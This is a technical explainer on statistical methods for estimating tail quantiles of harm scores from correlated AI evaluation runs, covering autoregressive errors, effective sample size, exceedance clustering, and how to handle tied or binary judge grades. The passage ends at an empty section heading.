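# Quantile regression with autoregressive errors for estimating tail risk from correlated AI evaluation runs

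## What are tail quantiles and correlated runs in AI evaluation?

Quantile regression estimates how a chosen quantile of a quantity, such as the level it stays at or below 95% of the time, changes with the conditions of measurement, whereas ordinary regression estimates how the average changes. Quantiles matter in AI testing because a system can behave acceptably on average and very badly in a small share of cases. Test results also tend to resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand unrelated results. Statisticians who reconstruct past temperatures have developed a version of quantile regression for one kind of resemblance, in which part of each error carries over into the next.

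In an invented example, an evaluator runs 1,000 tests on each of two AI systems, A and B, and gives every response a harm score from 0 to 100. System A scores 8 in 480 tests, 11 in another 480 and 22 in the remaining 40. System B scores 4 in 900 tests, 50 in 60 tests and 85 in the remaining 40.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 11 | 4 |
| 90th percentile | 11 | 4 |
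| 95th percentile | 11 | 50 |
| 99th percentile | 22 | 85 |

The two systems have equal means, and B looks safer on the median and even on the 90th percentile. Suppose, though, that responses scoring 50 or more give real help to somebody planning an attack. System A never reaches 50, while B does in one test out of ten, and an evaluator who looks only at the means can't tell.

### Runs, scores and tail quantiles

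An *evaluation run* is one execution of a test on an AI system, and it gives one score. A run may be a single question and answer or a long task with many steps. The score may measure harm or capability, and a higher score means more of whichever it measures.

F(y) is the probability that a run scores y or less. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ τ. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) sets out this convention. A *tail quantile* is a quantile with τ close to 1, usually 0.95 (the 95th percentile) or 0.99. For System B, F(4) is 0.90 and F(50) is 0.96, and 50 is the smallest score at which F reaches 0.95, so the 0.95 quantile is 50. An *exceedance* is a run that scores above the tail quantile. If scores vary continuously, a fraction 1 − τ of runs are exceedances. Ties can make the fraction smaller, as with System B, where only 4% of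 runs score above 50.

Koenker describes quantiles as local, meaning that probability can move around on either side of a quantile without changing it, as long as none crosses it. If the forty worst runs of System B scored 100 instead of 85, the mean would rise to 10.6 but the 0.95 quantile would stay at 50. The 0.95 quantile therefore marks where the worst 5% of runs begins, but doesn't measure how bad those runs are. An evaluator who cares about the difference between 85 and 100 also has to look at a higher τ.

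Another way to study the tail is to fix a score and ask how often runs reach it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a response is at least as severe as a given threshold. (They use τ for the threshold, whereas quantile regression uses it for the probability.) They treat the result as a property of the model together with a distribution of prompts. Tail quantiles also depend on the prompts, so a different mix can change the 0.95 quantile of the scores even if the model stays the same.

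Among n independent runs, about n(1 − τ) will exceed the τ quantile on average. For n = 1,000, that is 50 runs at the 0.95 quantile, 10 at the 0.99 quantile and one at the 0.999 quantile. Even very large tests can miss rarer failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method used at OpenAI in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real past conversations. They note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5%.

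Such failures matter because models in service handle billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Repeating the same request can be enough to produce rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took one answer to each, with the model always picking the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% drew at least one.

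### What independence means, and how runs lose it

The usual error bars assume that runs are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. "Independent" means that knowing one run's score does not help predict another's. "Identically distributed" means that all runs are drawn from the same distribution. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (2026) states the assumption for language models, which is that repeated queries under identical conditions are independent draws from one distribution that does not change over time. Under i.i.d. sampling, the standard error of a mean score, its typical distance from the true mean, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, where n is the number of runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error.

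Runs can be correlated because of their order, with each one resembling the run before it. The clearest example is a conversation, where a chatbot bases each reply on everything said earlier, the user reacts to that reply, and the next reply depends on both. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, argues that most turn-by-turn measures must inherit some of this dependence, though a few that record only the latest change have almost none. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next could produce the same pattern across whole tasks. In all these cases, neighbouring runs are more alike than runs far apart.

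Dependence can also come in *clusters*, groups of runs that share something that makes them alike. Several questions may refer to one passage of text, or several of the tested systems may derive from one base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular uses. The order of runs within a cluster doesn't matter. Ignoring clusters can make the standard error too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, on a reading test, the standard error that accounted for clusters was about three times the naive one.

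Evaluators normally want to know how a model performs on prompts in general. For that purpose, ten answers sampled from one prompt form a cluster, because they share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. The answers may well be independent once the prompt is fixed, but Miller warns against pooling them as if each were a new question.

The two patterns often occur together. In a set of fifty conversations, for example, each conversation is a cluster of ordered turns.

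### Autoregressive errors

The simplest model of dependence in order is the first-order autoregressive model, AR(1). Let u_t be the error of run t, meaning the gap between its score and the level that a regression gives for its test conditions. The model is

u_t = φu_(t−1) + ε_t

where φ is a fixed weight and ε_t, the *innovation*, is the part of the error that is new in run t. The innovations are independent of one another. With φ = 0.5, an unusual event that pushes one score up by 8 points adds 4 points to the next score, 2 to the one after and 1 to the one after that.

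The correlation between two errors k runs apart is φ^k. If the errors have mean zero, multiplying both sides of the equation by u_(t−k) and averaging gives φ times the covariance at distance k − 1. The innovation drops out because it is unrelated to anything earlier. Repeating this step k times gives k factors of φ. The correlation falls to about 0.03 after five runs when φ = 0.5, but is still about 0.35 after ten runs when φ = 0.9.

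All this requires the series to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same throughout. An AR(1) series can be stationary only if φ lies between −1 and 1. Its variance v then satisfies v = φ²v + σ², where σ² is the variance of the innovations, so v = σ²/(1 − φ²). At φ = 1 no finite v solves the equation, because past shocks never fade and the spread of the errors grows with every run. Stationary AR(1) errors are therefore identically distributed, as i.i.d. errors are, but they need not be independent.

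If the distribution of scores drifts while test conditions stay the same, the evaluator has no single 0.95 quantile to estimate. Such drift can happen in practice. Williams and colleagues observed that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one deployment of a model than between deployments, though changes to the models' standing instructions made the comparison harder to interpret.

### How many runs the dependent runs are worth

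The *effective sample size* is the number of independent runs that would give the same precision as the dependent runs at hand. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, derives it for a mean by adding up the correlations between all pairs of observations. For n runs with variance v and correlation ρ_k at distance k, the variance of the mean is

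(v/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ_k], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

Suppose that the correlation dies out well within the length of the series. The factor 1 − k/n is then close to 1 wherever ρ_k is large enough to matter. Putting in ρ_k = φ^k gives a geometric series with the sum φ/(1 − φ), and the bracket becomes (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). Hence

n_eff = n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

For φ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.5/1.5, or about 333. The standard error of the mean is therefore √3, or about 1.73, times what the i.i.d. formula gives.

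| φ | Effective runs out of 1,000 | Standard error relative to i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 667 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 4.36 |

The short formula is inaccurate when a series is too short for its correlation to fade. For ten runs with φ = 0.9, it gives an absurd effective sample size of 0.53, while the full sum gives 1.37. Evaluators also seldom know φ and have to estimate it from the same runs. Climate researchers have had this problem with temperature records. In simulations reported in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean* (Zwiers and von Storch, 1993), tests that used an estimated correlation produced too many false alarms, and the error became small only when the effective sample size was above roughly 30.

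A different formula applies to clusters. If every pair of runs in a cluster of N has the same correlation ρ, the cluster gives as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to repeated ratings of one item. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, however large N is. In a worked example by Miller, a model gets each question either right or wrong, and its chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to one question is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Ten answers to one question then give as much information as 2.5 single answers to separate questions, and a million answers give less than 3 would.

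So the remedy depends on the kind of dependence. Doubling the length of an AR(1) series doubles its effective sample size, provided φ stays the same. But an evaluator who doubles the number of answers per prompt may gain almost nothing, and would do better to write more prompts. The effective size of a series can also level off if the correlation depends on the time between measurements. Zięba shows that this happens when more measurements are taken in a fixed period, because neighbouring ones become more alike.

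The figure of 333 applies only to estimating a mean. Zwiers and von Storch stress that effective sample size has no absolute value, because the information lost to correlation depends on which feature of the data is estimated. For a tail quantile, the loss depends on whether exceedances cluster. Scores can be strongly dependent in the middle of their range but nearly independent at the top, or the reverse.

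*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced quantile regression by extending the ordinary sample quantile to linear models. The method minimises an asymmetric absolute error, now known as the check loss. *A Methodology for Robust Multiproxy Paleoclimate Reconstructions* (Janson and Rajaratnam, 2013) combined quantile regression with autoregressive errors to infer past temperatures from natural records such as tree rings. The recent work on rare AI outputs by Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Eshra and colleagues draws instead on extreme value theory and methods for simulating rare events.

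## How does quantile regression estimate a tail quantile, and how precisely?

The check loss of an error u at level τ is

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1[u < 0])

where 1[u < 0] equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. To estimate a quantile of some scores, one takes u to be a score minus a candidate value for the quantile. A score above the candidate adds τ times its distance to the total loss, and a score below adds 1 − τ times its distance. At τ = 0.95, a score one point above the candidate therefore adds 19 times as much loss as a score one point below. The candidate with the smallest total loss has to lie high enough that few scores remain above it.

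Take the ten scores 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14, 30 and 90, with τ = 0.75. The sample quantile is 14, and minimising the check loss gives the same answer:

| Candidate | Loss from scores above | Loss from scores below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.00 | 5.25 | 89.25 |
| 10 | 78.00 | 8.25 | 86.25 |
| 14 | 69.00 | 15.25 | 84.25 |
| 30 | 45.00 | 47.25 | 92.25 |
| 90 | 0.00 | 182.25 | 182.25 |

Between 10 and 14, seven scores lie below the candidate and three above, so raising it by one point changes the total loss by 7 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −0.5. Between 14 and 30, eight lie below and two above, and the change is +0.5. The loss is therefore smallest at 14. The same holds for a whole distribution. *Quantile methods* (Arellano, 2009) shows that the expected loss changes at the rate F(r) − τ as the candidate r rises, so it stops falling where F(r) reaches τ. If τ were 0.8, the rate for the ten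 scores would be zero between 14 and 30. Every value in that range would minimise the loss, and the quantile is the smallest of them.

### Adding test conditions

An evaluator usually wants to know how the tail quantile changes with the test conditions. Let y_t be the score of run t, and let x_t be a list of numbers that describe the run. The list starts with a 1 for the constant and may also include a 1 or 0 for an adversarial or ordinary prompt, the logarithm of the model's size, and the logarithm of its token budget (the limit on how much text it may produce). The linear model sets the τ-quantile of the score under those conditions to x_t′β(τ), the sum of the items in the list, each multiplied by its coefficient. Quantile regression estimates β(τ) by choosing the coefficients b that minimise the total of ρ_τ(y_t − x_t′b) over all runs.

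Suppose the fitted 0.95 quantile of a harm score is 12, plus 25 for an adversarial prompt, plus 6 for every tenfold increase in the token budget above 1,000. For an adversarial prompt with a budget of 10,000 tokens, the fitted quantile is 12 + 25 + 6 = 43. If prompt type were the only covariate, the method would return the sample 0.95 quantile of the scores for each type. With 100 adversarial prompts among 1,000 runs, the estimate for adversarial prompts would then depend on about five scores above it.

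The coefficients can differ from one τ to another. For example, ordinary and adversarial prompts might both produce Gaussian scores with mean 20, but with standard deviations of 5 and 10 respectively. Ordinary regression would find no effect of prompt type, and neither would quantile regression at the median. But the 0.95 quantiles would differ by 8.2 points (28.2 and 36.4), and the 0.99 quantiles by 11.6. Chen, Galvao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-smoothing Uniform Inference for Quantile Regression*, found the same pattern when they predicted monthly returns on US shares from the market's recent volatility. The estimated effect was negative in the lower tail, close to zero around the median and positive in the upper tail.

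Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe the result as an ensemble of models, one for each quantile. The software fits each model separately, so two fitted lines can cross. For some test conditions, the estimated 0.99 quantile then lies below the estimated 0.95 quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. Arellano notes that a linear form may conflict with the requirement that quantiles rise with τ.

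The check loss has a kink at zero, so it is minimised by linear programming instead of the usual method of setting a derivative to zero. Each error is split into a positive part u⁺ and a negative part u⁻, both non-negative, and the task is to minimise the sum of τu⁺ + (1 − τ)u⁻ subject to y_t − x_t′b = u⁺ − u⁻ for every run. Both the sum and the constraints are linear, so standard algorithms solve the problem quickly. According to its developers, the statistics program EViews fitted a median regression with 16 explanatory variables to 20,000 observations in about 1.2 seconds on a Pentium 4, a processor from the early 2000s. Computing time is therefore no obstacle for evaluation sets of the usual size.

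### From a count of exceedances to a standard error

In 1,000 independent runs, the number that exceed the true 0.95 quantile averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 6.9. If 57 runs exceed it, the estimate is too high, because it has to move up past seven runs to leave 50 above it. How far it moves depends on how densely the scores are packed there. For Gaussian scores, the density f at the 0.95 quantile is 0.103 per standard deviation of the scores, so 1,000 runs have a density of about 103 runs per standard deviation near that point. Moving past 6.9 runs therefore shifts the estimate by 6.9/103 = 0.067 standard deviations of the scores, which is its standard error.

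In general, the variance of a sample quantile from n independent runs is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²).

The version for regression and dependent runs comes from econometrics. Let e_t = y_t − x_t′β(τ) be the error of run t, measured from the true quantile. Chen and colleagues give the large-sample covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients, which is D⁻¹ΛD⁻¹ divided by n, with

D = E[f(0 | x_t) x_t x_t′]

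Λ = Σ Cov(z_t, z_(t−j)), with j running over all whole numbers, negative ones included

z_t = x_t(τ − 1[e_t ≤ 0]).

D measures how densely the scores lie near the quantile. The term f(0 | x_t) is the density of the error at zero, where the quantile lies, under the conditions x_t. Λ measures how much the exceedances vary. The bracket in z_t is the *exceedance indicator*, 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, minus its average of 1 − τ, so it equals τ for an exceedance and τ − 1 for any other run. Λ is the long-run variance of z_t, which is the variance of one term plus its covariances with all earlier and later terms.

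If the runs are independent, every covariance between them is zero. Cai and Long (2026), in *Robust Inference for Time Series Quantile Regression*, note that Λ then reduces to τ(1 − τ)E[x_t x_t′]. Without covariates, x_t is 1, so D = f and Λ = τ(1 − τ), and the general formula reduces to the simple one.

### Why the tail is harder to estimate

As τ approaches 1, the factor τ(1 − τ) shrinks, which makes the estimate more precise, but the density f also shrinks, which makes it less precise. Arellano observes that the second effect usually outweighs the first. For 1,000 Gaussian scores at τ = 0.99, the number of exceedances has a standard deviation of only 3.1 runs, compared with 6.9 at τ = 0.95. But the density near the 0.99 quantile is only about 27 runs per standard deviation of the scores. The standard error is the ratio of these two numbers, and it rises from 0.067 score standard deviations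 at τ = 0.95 to 0.118 at τ = 0.99. Reducing it to 0.067 again would take about 3,100 runs.

Heavier tails make runs near the quantile even sparser. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped but has many more extreme values than the Gaussian. With 1,000 runs from it, the standard error is 0.088 of the distribution's standard deviation at the 0.95 quantile and 0.306 at the 0.99 quantile.

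In practice f is unknown. SAS's manual *The QUANTREG Procedure* describes how to estimate its reciprocal 1/f, the *sparsity*, from the gap between two nearby sample quantiles. For 1,000 Gaussian scores and τ = 0.99, one common rule for the width of that gap compares the 0.983 and 0.997 quantiles, so the density estimate depends on roughly the third to the seventeenth highest scores. Even if both quantiles were known exactly, the estimated sparsity would be about 45 instead of 37.5, because the quantile curve bends sharply upwards there, and the standard error would be about a fifth too large. Further into the tail, where only a handful of scores exceed the quantile, the whole approximation fails and other methods are needed.

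### Independent and AR(1) scores compared

If the 1,000 scores instead follow a stationary Gaussian AR(1) model with φ = 0.5 and the same overall spread, the density at the 0.95 quantile is still 0.103. Hwang and Valdés (2025) point out in *HAR Inference for Quantile Regression in Time Series* that D has the same form whether or not the data are dependent, and only Λ changes. The difference in precision therefore depends on how strongly the exceedance indicators are correlated.

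Two scores k runs apart have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.5^k, which gives the probability that both exceed the 0.95 quantile. The correlation between their indicators is

[P(both exceed) − 0.05²] / (0.95 × 0.05).

The probability that two neighbouring runs both exceed the quantile is about 0.0122, so the correlation between their exceedances is 0.20. This correlation falls to 0.077 for runs two apart and 0.033 for runs three apart, and the correlations at all distances add up to about 0.343. Each counts twice, once for earlier and once for later runs, so the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.343 = 1.69 and the standard error of the quantile estimate rises from 0.067 to 0.087. The 1,000 runs therefore give about the same precision as 593 independent ones.

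The same calculation for other quantities gives the following figures, with standard errors in standard deviations of the score.

| Quantity | Standard error, independent | Standard error, AR(1) | Variance factor | Effective runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.032 | 0.055 | 3.00 | 333 |
| Median | 0.040 | 0.060 | 2.31 | 433 |
| 0.95 quantile | 0.067 | 0.087 | 1.69 | 593 |
| 0.99 quantile | 0.118 | 0.137 | 1.35 | 738 |

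These figures are calculated for an ideal distribution, not measured on AI systems. The indicators are less correlated than the scores because the run after a high score is expected to be only half as far above the mean. After a run exactly at the 0.95 quantile, which is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, the next run is expected to be 0.82 standard deviations above it. The next run exceeds the quantile only if its own innovation is large, which has a probability of about 17%.

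An evaluator who used the mean's effective sample size of 333 for the 0.95 quantile would report a standard error of 0.116, a third too large. Ignoring the dependence makes the standard error too small, so a nominal 95% interval for the 0.95 quantile would contain the true value only about 87% of the time. With φ = 0.9, the variance factor is about 8.6 for the quantile, compared with 19 for the mean, and an interval that ignored the dependence would contain the true value only about half the time.

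### When exceedances cluster more than the scores suggest

With Gaussian innovations, an exceedance of the 0.95 quantile is followed by another with probability 0.24. This probability falls to 0.13 at the 0.99 quantile and 0.05 at the 0.999 quantile, and it approaches zero further into the tail. With heavy-tailed innovations, it stays above zero. Suppose the probability of an innovation larger than y falls off like y^(−α). A very high score then usually results from one very large innovation, and φ times that innovation carries over to the next run. Far into the tail, the probability that an exceedance is followed by another approaches φ^α. With φ = 0.5, this is one in eight for α = 3 and one in two for α = 1, a tail so heavy that the scores have no mean. For α = 1, the variance factor for a far tail quantile approaches 3, compared with 1 in the Gaussian case.

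Exceedances can also cluster when the scores are uncorrelated. *Inference in Predictive Quantile Regressions* (2023) gives the example of GARCH models, which econometricians use for series whose spread changes over time. Large values tend to follow large values in such a series, so exceedance indicators are correlated at every level except the median. Hwang and Valdés add that this correlation can occur even if the regression has the right form and past data do not predict the mean of each error.

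A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that runs come in stretches of 50, and that each stretch is steady or erratic with equal probability. All scores are independent Gaussian draws around the same mean, but their standard deviation is 1 in steady stretches and 3 in erratic ones. The correlation between any two scores is zero, so the usual standard error of the mean is correct. The 0.95 quantile is about 3.85 above the mean. Nearly all exceedances fall in erratic stretches, where one run in ten exceeds the quantile. Within a stretch, the indicators therefore have a correlation of about 0.052. Because each run shares its stretch with 49 others, even this small correlation gives a variance factor of 1 + 49 × 0.052, or about 3.6. A thousand runs are then equivalent to about 280 independent runs for estimating the 0.95 quantile, but to the full thousand for estimating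 the mean.

So the mean's correction can be too large for a tail quantile or much too small. To find out which, an evaluator has to check the exceedance indicators for autocorrelation rather than the scores. The stretches are clusters, and Yoon and Galvao (2020), in *Cluster robust covariance matrix estimation in panel quantile regression with individual fixed effects*, find that conventional standard errors can seriously understate the uncertainty when repeated outcomes of the same individual are correlated over time.

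### The order of test conditions

With covariates, the loss of precision from correlated runs also depends on the order of the runs. If the covariates are independent of the errors, each covariance in Λ is the product of two averages, one computed from the two runs' covariates and the other from their exceedance terms. Dependence in the exceedances therefore matters most for a covariate that stays the same for many runs in a row.

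If half of the 1,000 runs in the earlier AR(1) example with φ = 0.5 use adversarial prompts and half use ordinary ones, the standard error of the difference between the two 0.95 quantiles depends on the order of the prompts. It would be 0.134 standard deviations if the runs were independent. With correlated runs, it is 0.174 when all the ordinary prompts come first and 0.134 when the order is random, because the covariances then cancel on average. Strict alternation lowers it to 0.112, because neighbouring runs share much of their error and the comparison removes part of it. This assumes that errors carry over equally between runs of either type.

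In simulations by Cai and Long, conventional tests at the 5% level also rejected true hypotheses too often when the errors were correlated. The errors followed an AR(1) model, and the three covariates had correlations of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.53 between neighbouring observations. The excess was largest for the covariate with a correlation of 0.95 and noticeably smaller for the one with 0.53.

### What dependence does to the estimate itself

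Dependence changes the standard error, but it need not bias the estimate. In a large sample, quantile regression finds the coefficients for which

E[x_t(τ − 1[e_t ≤ 0])] = 0.

This condition requires the error's τ-quantile, given the covariates, to be zero. In other words, under any of the test conditions, a share τ of scores must lie at or below the modelled quantile. The condition applies to each run separately, so it does not depend on how runs are related. Under *weak dependence*, where runs far apart are nearly independent, the share of exceedances in a long series still converges to its true value. Ordinary quantile regression then estimates the correct marginal quantile, which is the quantile over all runs under given test conditions, without conditioning on the results of earlier runs.

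Chen and colleagues require the series to be stationary, its dependence to fade at least as fast as a geometric series, and the scores to have a smooth, positive density around the quantile. Stationary Gaussian AR(1) errors satisfy these requirements, but scores with only a few possible values have no such density. Katsouris (2023), in *Quantile Time Series Regression Models Revisited*, describes the simplest model that fits, in which the errors depend on one another but not on the covariates. Each covariate then shifts all quantiles equally, and only the intercept changes with τ.

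The condition on the error can fail if the evaluator chooses test conditions in response to earlier results. Suppose a team raises the token budget after every run that scores above the median and lowers it after every other run, but the budget has no effect on scores. With Gaussian AR(1) scores and φ = 0.5, the runs with a large budget follow high scores, so they tend to score higher than usual. Their 0.95 quantile is 1.92 standard deviations above the overall mean, compared with 1.10 for the other runs. Quantile regression on the budget alone would estimate an effect of 0.82 standard deviations, and adding runs would make this false result look more certain. Choosing the budgets before testing starts, or at random, avoids this problem.

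If the true quantile curve isn't linear, what the regression estimates also changes, though less drastically. Hwang and Valdés note that the fitted line then estimates the weighted least-squares linear approximation to that curve.

Even when the condition holds, the error bar can be wrong. Galvao and Yoon (2024) state in *HAC Covariance Matrix Estimation in Quantile Regression* that the conventional standard errors are invalid if the regression errors are serially correlated. Cai and Long tested this at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, with 100 to 1,000 observations and AR(1) errors. The conventional test rejected a true hypothesis close to the intended 5% of the time at φ = 0, but too often at φ = 0.5 and more so at φ = 0.9. They then applied several methods to 456 months of US house-price growth. Each observation was a twelve-month change, so neighbouring observations overlapped and were bound to be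 correlated. The conventional bands were generally much narrower than those that allowed for dependence. With the conventional bands, income growth appeared to have a negative effect over much of the distribution, but the evidence for this was weaker with the wider bands.

Standard software does not necessarily protect against this. EViews offers standard errors for independent, identically distributed data and for independent data whose distribution varies, along with resampling methods for either case, but none of these covers correlated runs. In SAS, the sparsity method defaults to an interval labeled "non-iid", which an evaluator could easily mistake for one that handles dependence. This interval allows the density of the errors to differ between test conditions but leaves out the covariances between runs, which have to be estimated from the data or derived from a model of the dependence.

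## How can harmful outputs be scored so that a tail quantile exists?

Many automated judges in safety tests only label an output harmful or not harmful. If a harmful output counts as 1 and any other as 0, the τ-quantile is 0 when the harm rate is 1 − τ or less, and 1 when it is higher. The 0.95 quantile therefore shows only whether the harm rate is above 5%. It is 0 for a system that gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time and for one that does so 4.9% of the time, but 1 at 5.1%.

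Close to that point, more data don't help. Jentsch and Leucht (2015), in *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data*, give the example of a fair coin with sides labelled 0 and 1. The true median is 0 by the usual convention, but the median of a large sample is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. The 0.95 quantile of harm verdicts behaves the same way when the harm rate is exactly 5%.

A judge's mistakes can also push the quantile from 0 to 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The judge with the fewest false alarms, JADES, flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. If a system never gave a harmful answer, the 0.95 quantile of the verdicts would be 1 with a false-alarm rate of 5.8% and 0 with a rate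 of 3.9%.

### Quantities with a usable tail

Quantile regression needs a score that can take many values. An evaluator can grade the severity of each output, compute the harm rate of a batch of runs, or estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful output, which Jones and colleagues call the query's *elicitation probability*. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even if each output is only classified as harmful or not.

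| Quantity | One observation | What the 0.95 quantile gives |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | One output | The severity that 95% of outputs do not exceed |
| Harm rate | One batch or day | The rate that 95% of batches or days do not exceed |
| Elicitation probability | One query | The probability that 95% of queries do not exceed |

These quantities measure different things. Suppose that two systems both give harmful outputs 1% of the time. In the first, every query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, while in the second, 1% of queries always produce one and the rest never do. The 0.995 quantile of the elicitation probability is 1% for the first system and 100% for the second. Daily harm rates would not distinguish the two systems if each day's queries were a new random sample, but they could show that a system had become worse over time.

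The choice also determines the sample size. If an evaluator samples 10,000 answers to each of 313 queries, there are 3.13 million outputs but only 313 elicitation probabilities, about 16 of which lie above the 0.95 quantile.

Elicitation probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude, so a regression may fit their logarithms better. Quantiles of the logarithms can be converted back to quantiles of the probabilities because the logarithm preserves order. If the 0.95 quantile of the base-10 logarithm is −2, the 0.95 quantile of the probability is 0.01. Means can't be converted this way. An estimate of zero has no logarithm, but the evaluator can replace it with a tiny value such as one in a million. This doesn't change the sample's tail quantile as long as that quantile is well above the tiny value.

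### Tied scores

A graded judge avoids the yes-or-no problem but may have only a few grades. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced 313 prohibited requests and two versions of a judge. One version asks a language model whether the response is a refusal, then has it rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other response gets the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so there are nine possible scores. The other version is a small model trained to give a single grade from 1 to 5, so after rescaling the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

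Suppose that a system's scores on the five-value scale have this distribution:

| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 90.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Share at or below | 90.0% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The 0.95 quantile is 0.5. Its usual standard error requires a density f near the quantile, which scores with only five possible values don't have. Software can report a standard error anyway, commonly by estimating the density from two nearby quantiles. With 1,000 runs whose shares match the table, these would be the 0.929 and 0.971 quantiles, which equal 0.25 and 0.75 and give a standard error of about 0.08. For the 0.99 quantile, both nearby quantiles equal 1, so the reported standard error is zero.

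Neither number describes how the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the test. In independent samples of 1,000 runs, the estimated 0.95 quantile would be 0.5 about 79% of the time and 0.75 about 20% of the time. With 10,000 runs, it would be 0.5 about 99% of the time. A large enough sample is almost certain to give 0.5 because more than 95% of runs score 0.5 or less. If exactly 95% did, the estimate would keep varying between samples however large they were, as with the coin.

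The ordinary bootstrap does not reliably solve this problem. It draws many samples of the original size from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their quantiles to measure uncertainty. In the coin example, about half of these resamples should have a median of 0. Jentsch and Leucht prove that the actual proportion is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the bootstrap may make an uncertain median look nearly certain. They recover the right answer by drawing much smaller resamples, such as 464 observations from 10,000. For a single quantile, this works even if the data are weakly dependent, although the intervals tend to be too wide.

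Another remedy is *jittering*, which breaks ties by adding small random noise. *Quantiles for counts* (Machado and Santos Silva, 2005) showed that jittering makes standard quantile regression usable for counts such as 0, 1 and 2. For the five-value judge, the evaluator would add a random number between 0 and 0.25 to each score, fit the regression, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and average the coefficients. In the example, 93% of runs have an original score below 0.5 and another 2.5% score exactly 0.5. The 0.95 quantile is therefore four-fifths of the way through the group that scored 0.5, and its jittered value is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.70. The density there is 0.025/0.25 = 0.1, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 for 1,000 independent runs.

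Jittering makes the estimate sensitive to changes that leave the original quantile the same. If new test conditions raised the scores of 0.4% of runs from 0 to 1, the original 0.95 quantile would stay at 0.5, but the jittered one would rise from 0.70 to 0.74.

However, the density comes from the added noise, and the decimals don't measure severity. If 96% of runs scored 0, the jittered 0.95 quantile would be 0.247, even though the quantile of the original scores would be 0. To return to the judge's scale, the evaluator has to round down to the nearest original value. The noise also makes each fit more variable, so the method averages over many fits. Geraci and Farcomeni (2019) add in *Mid-Quantile Regression for Discrete Responses* that jittering may require equally spaced values. The StrongREJECT scores are equally spaced as numbers, but the step from 0 to 0.25 may not represent the same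 increase in severity as the step from 0.75 to 1.

Geraci and Farcomeni instead use *mid-quantiles*, which need no noise or equal spacing. They place each value at the middle of its step in the cumulative distribution and draw straight lines between these points. In the example, 0.5 is at 94.25% and 0.75 is at 96.75%, so the 0.95 mid-quantile is 0.575. Their regression method was more stable and precise than jittering in their tests, though they caution that this may not hold generally. Their simulations went no higher than the 0.8 quantile, so they don't show how well the method works at 0.95. Mid-quantiles don't solve the problem with yes-or-no data either. If 2% of outputs are harmful, the 0.95 mid-quantile is 0.92, which is just the harm rate plus 0.9.

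When outputs are graded on a fixed rubric, it may be better to report the share of runs at each grade, or above a severity threshold chosen in advance, than a tail quantile. The software described in NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* similarly gives percentiles for scores on a continuous range but only the distribution over grades for rubric scores. Averaging several judge ratings of each output could give a finer scale, though repeated ratings may share the same errors.

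Grades may be least reliable in the tail, and breaking ties does not correct a wrong grade. Souly and colleagues compared their five-value judge with human raters and found an average error of 0.084 over all responses. For responses that the raters scored above zero, the average error was 0.244, almost a full step on the scale.

### Noise in estimated rates

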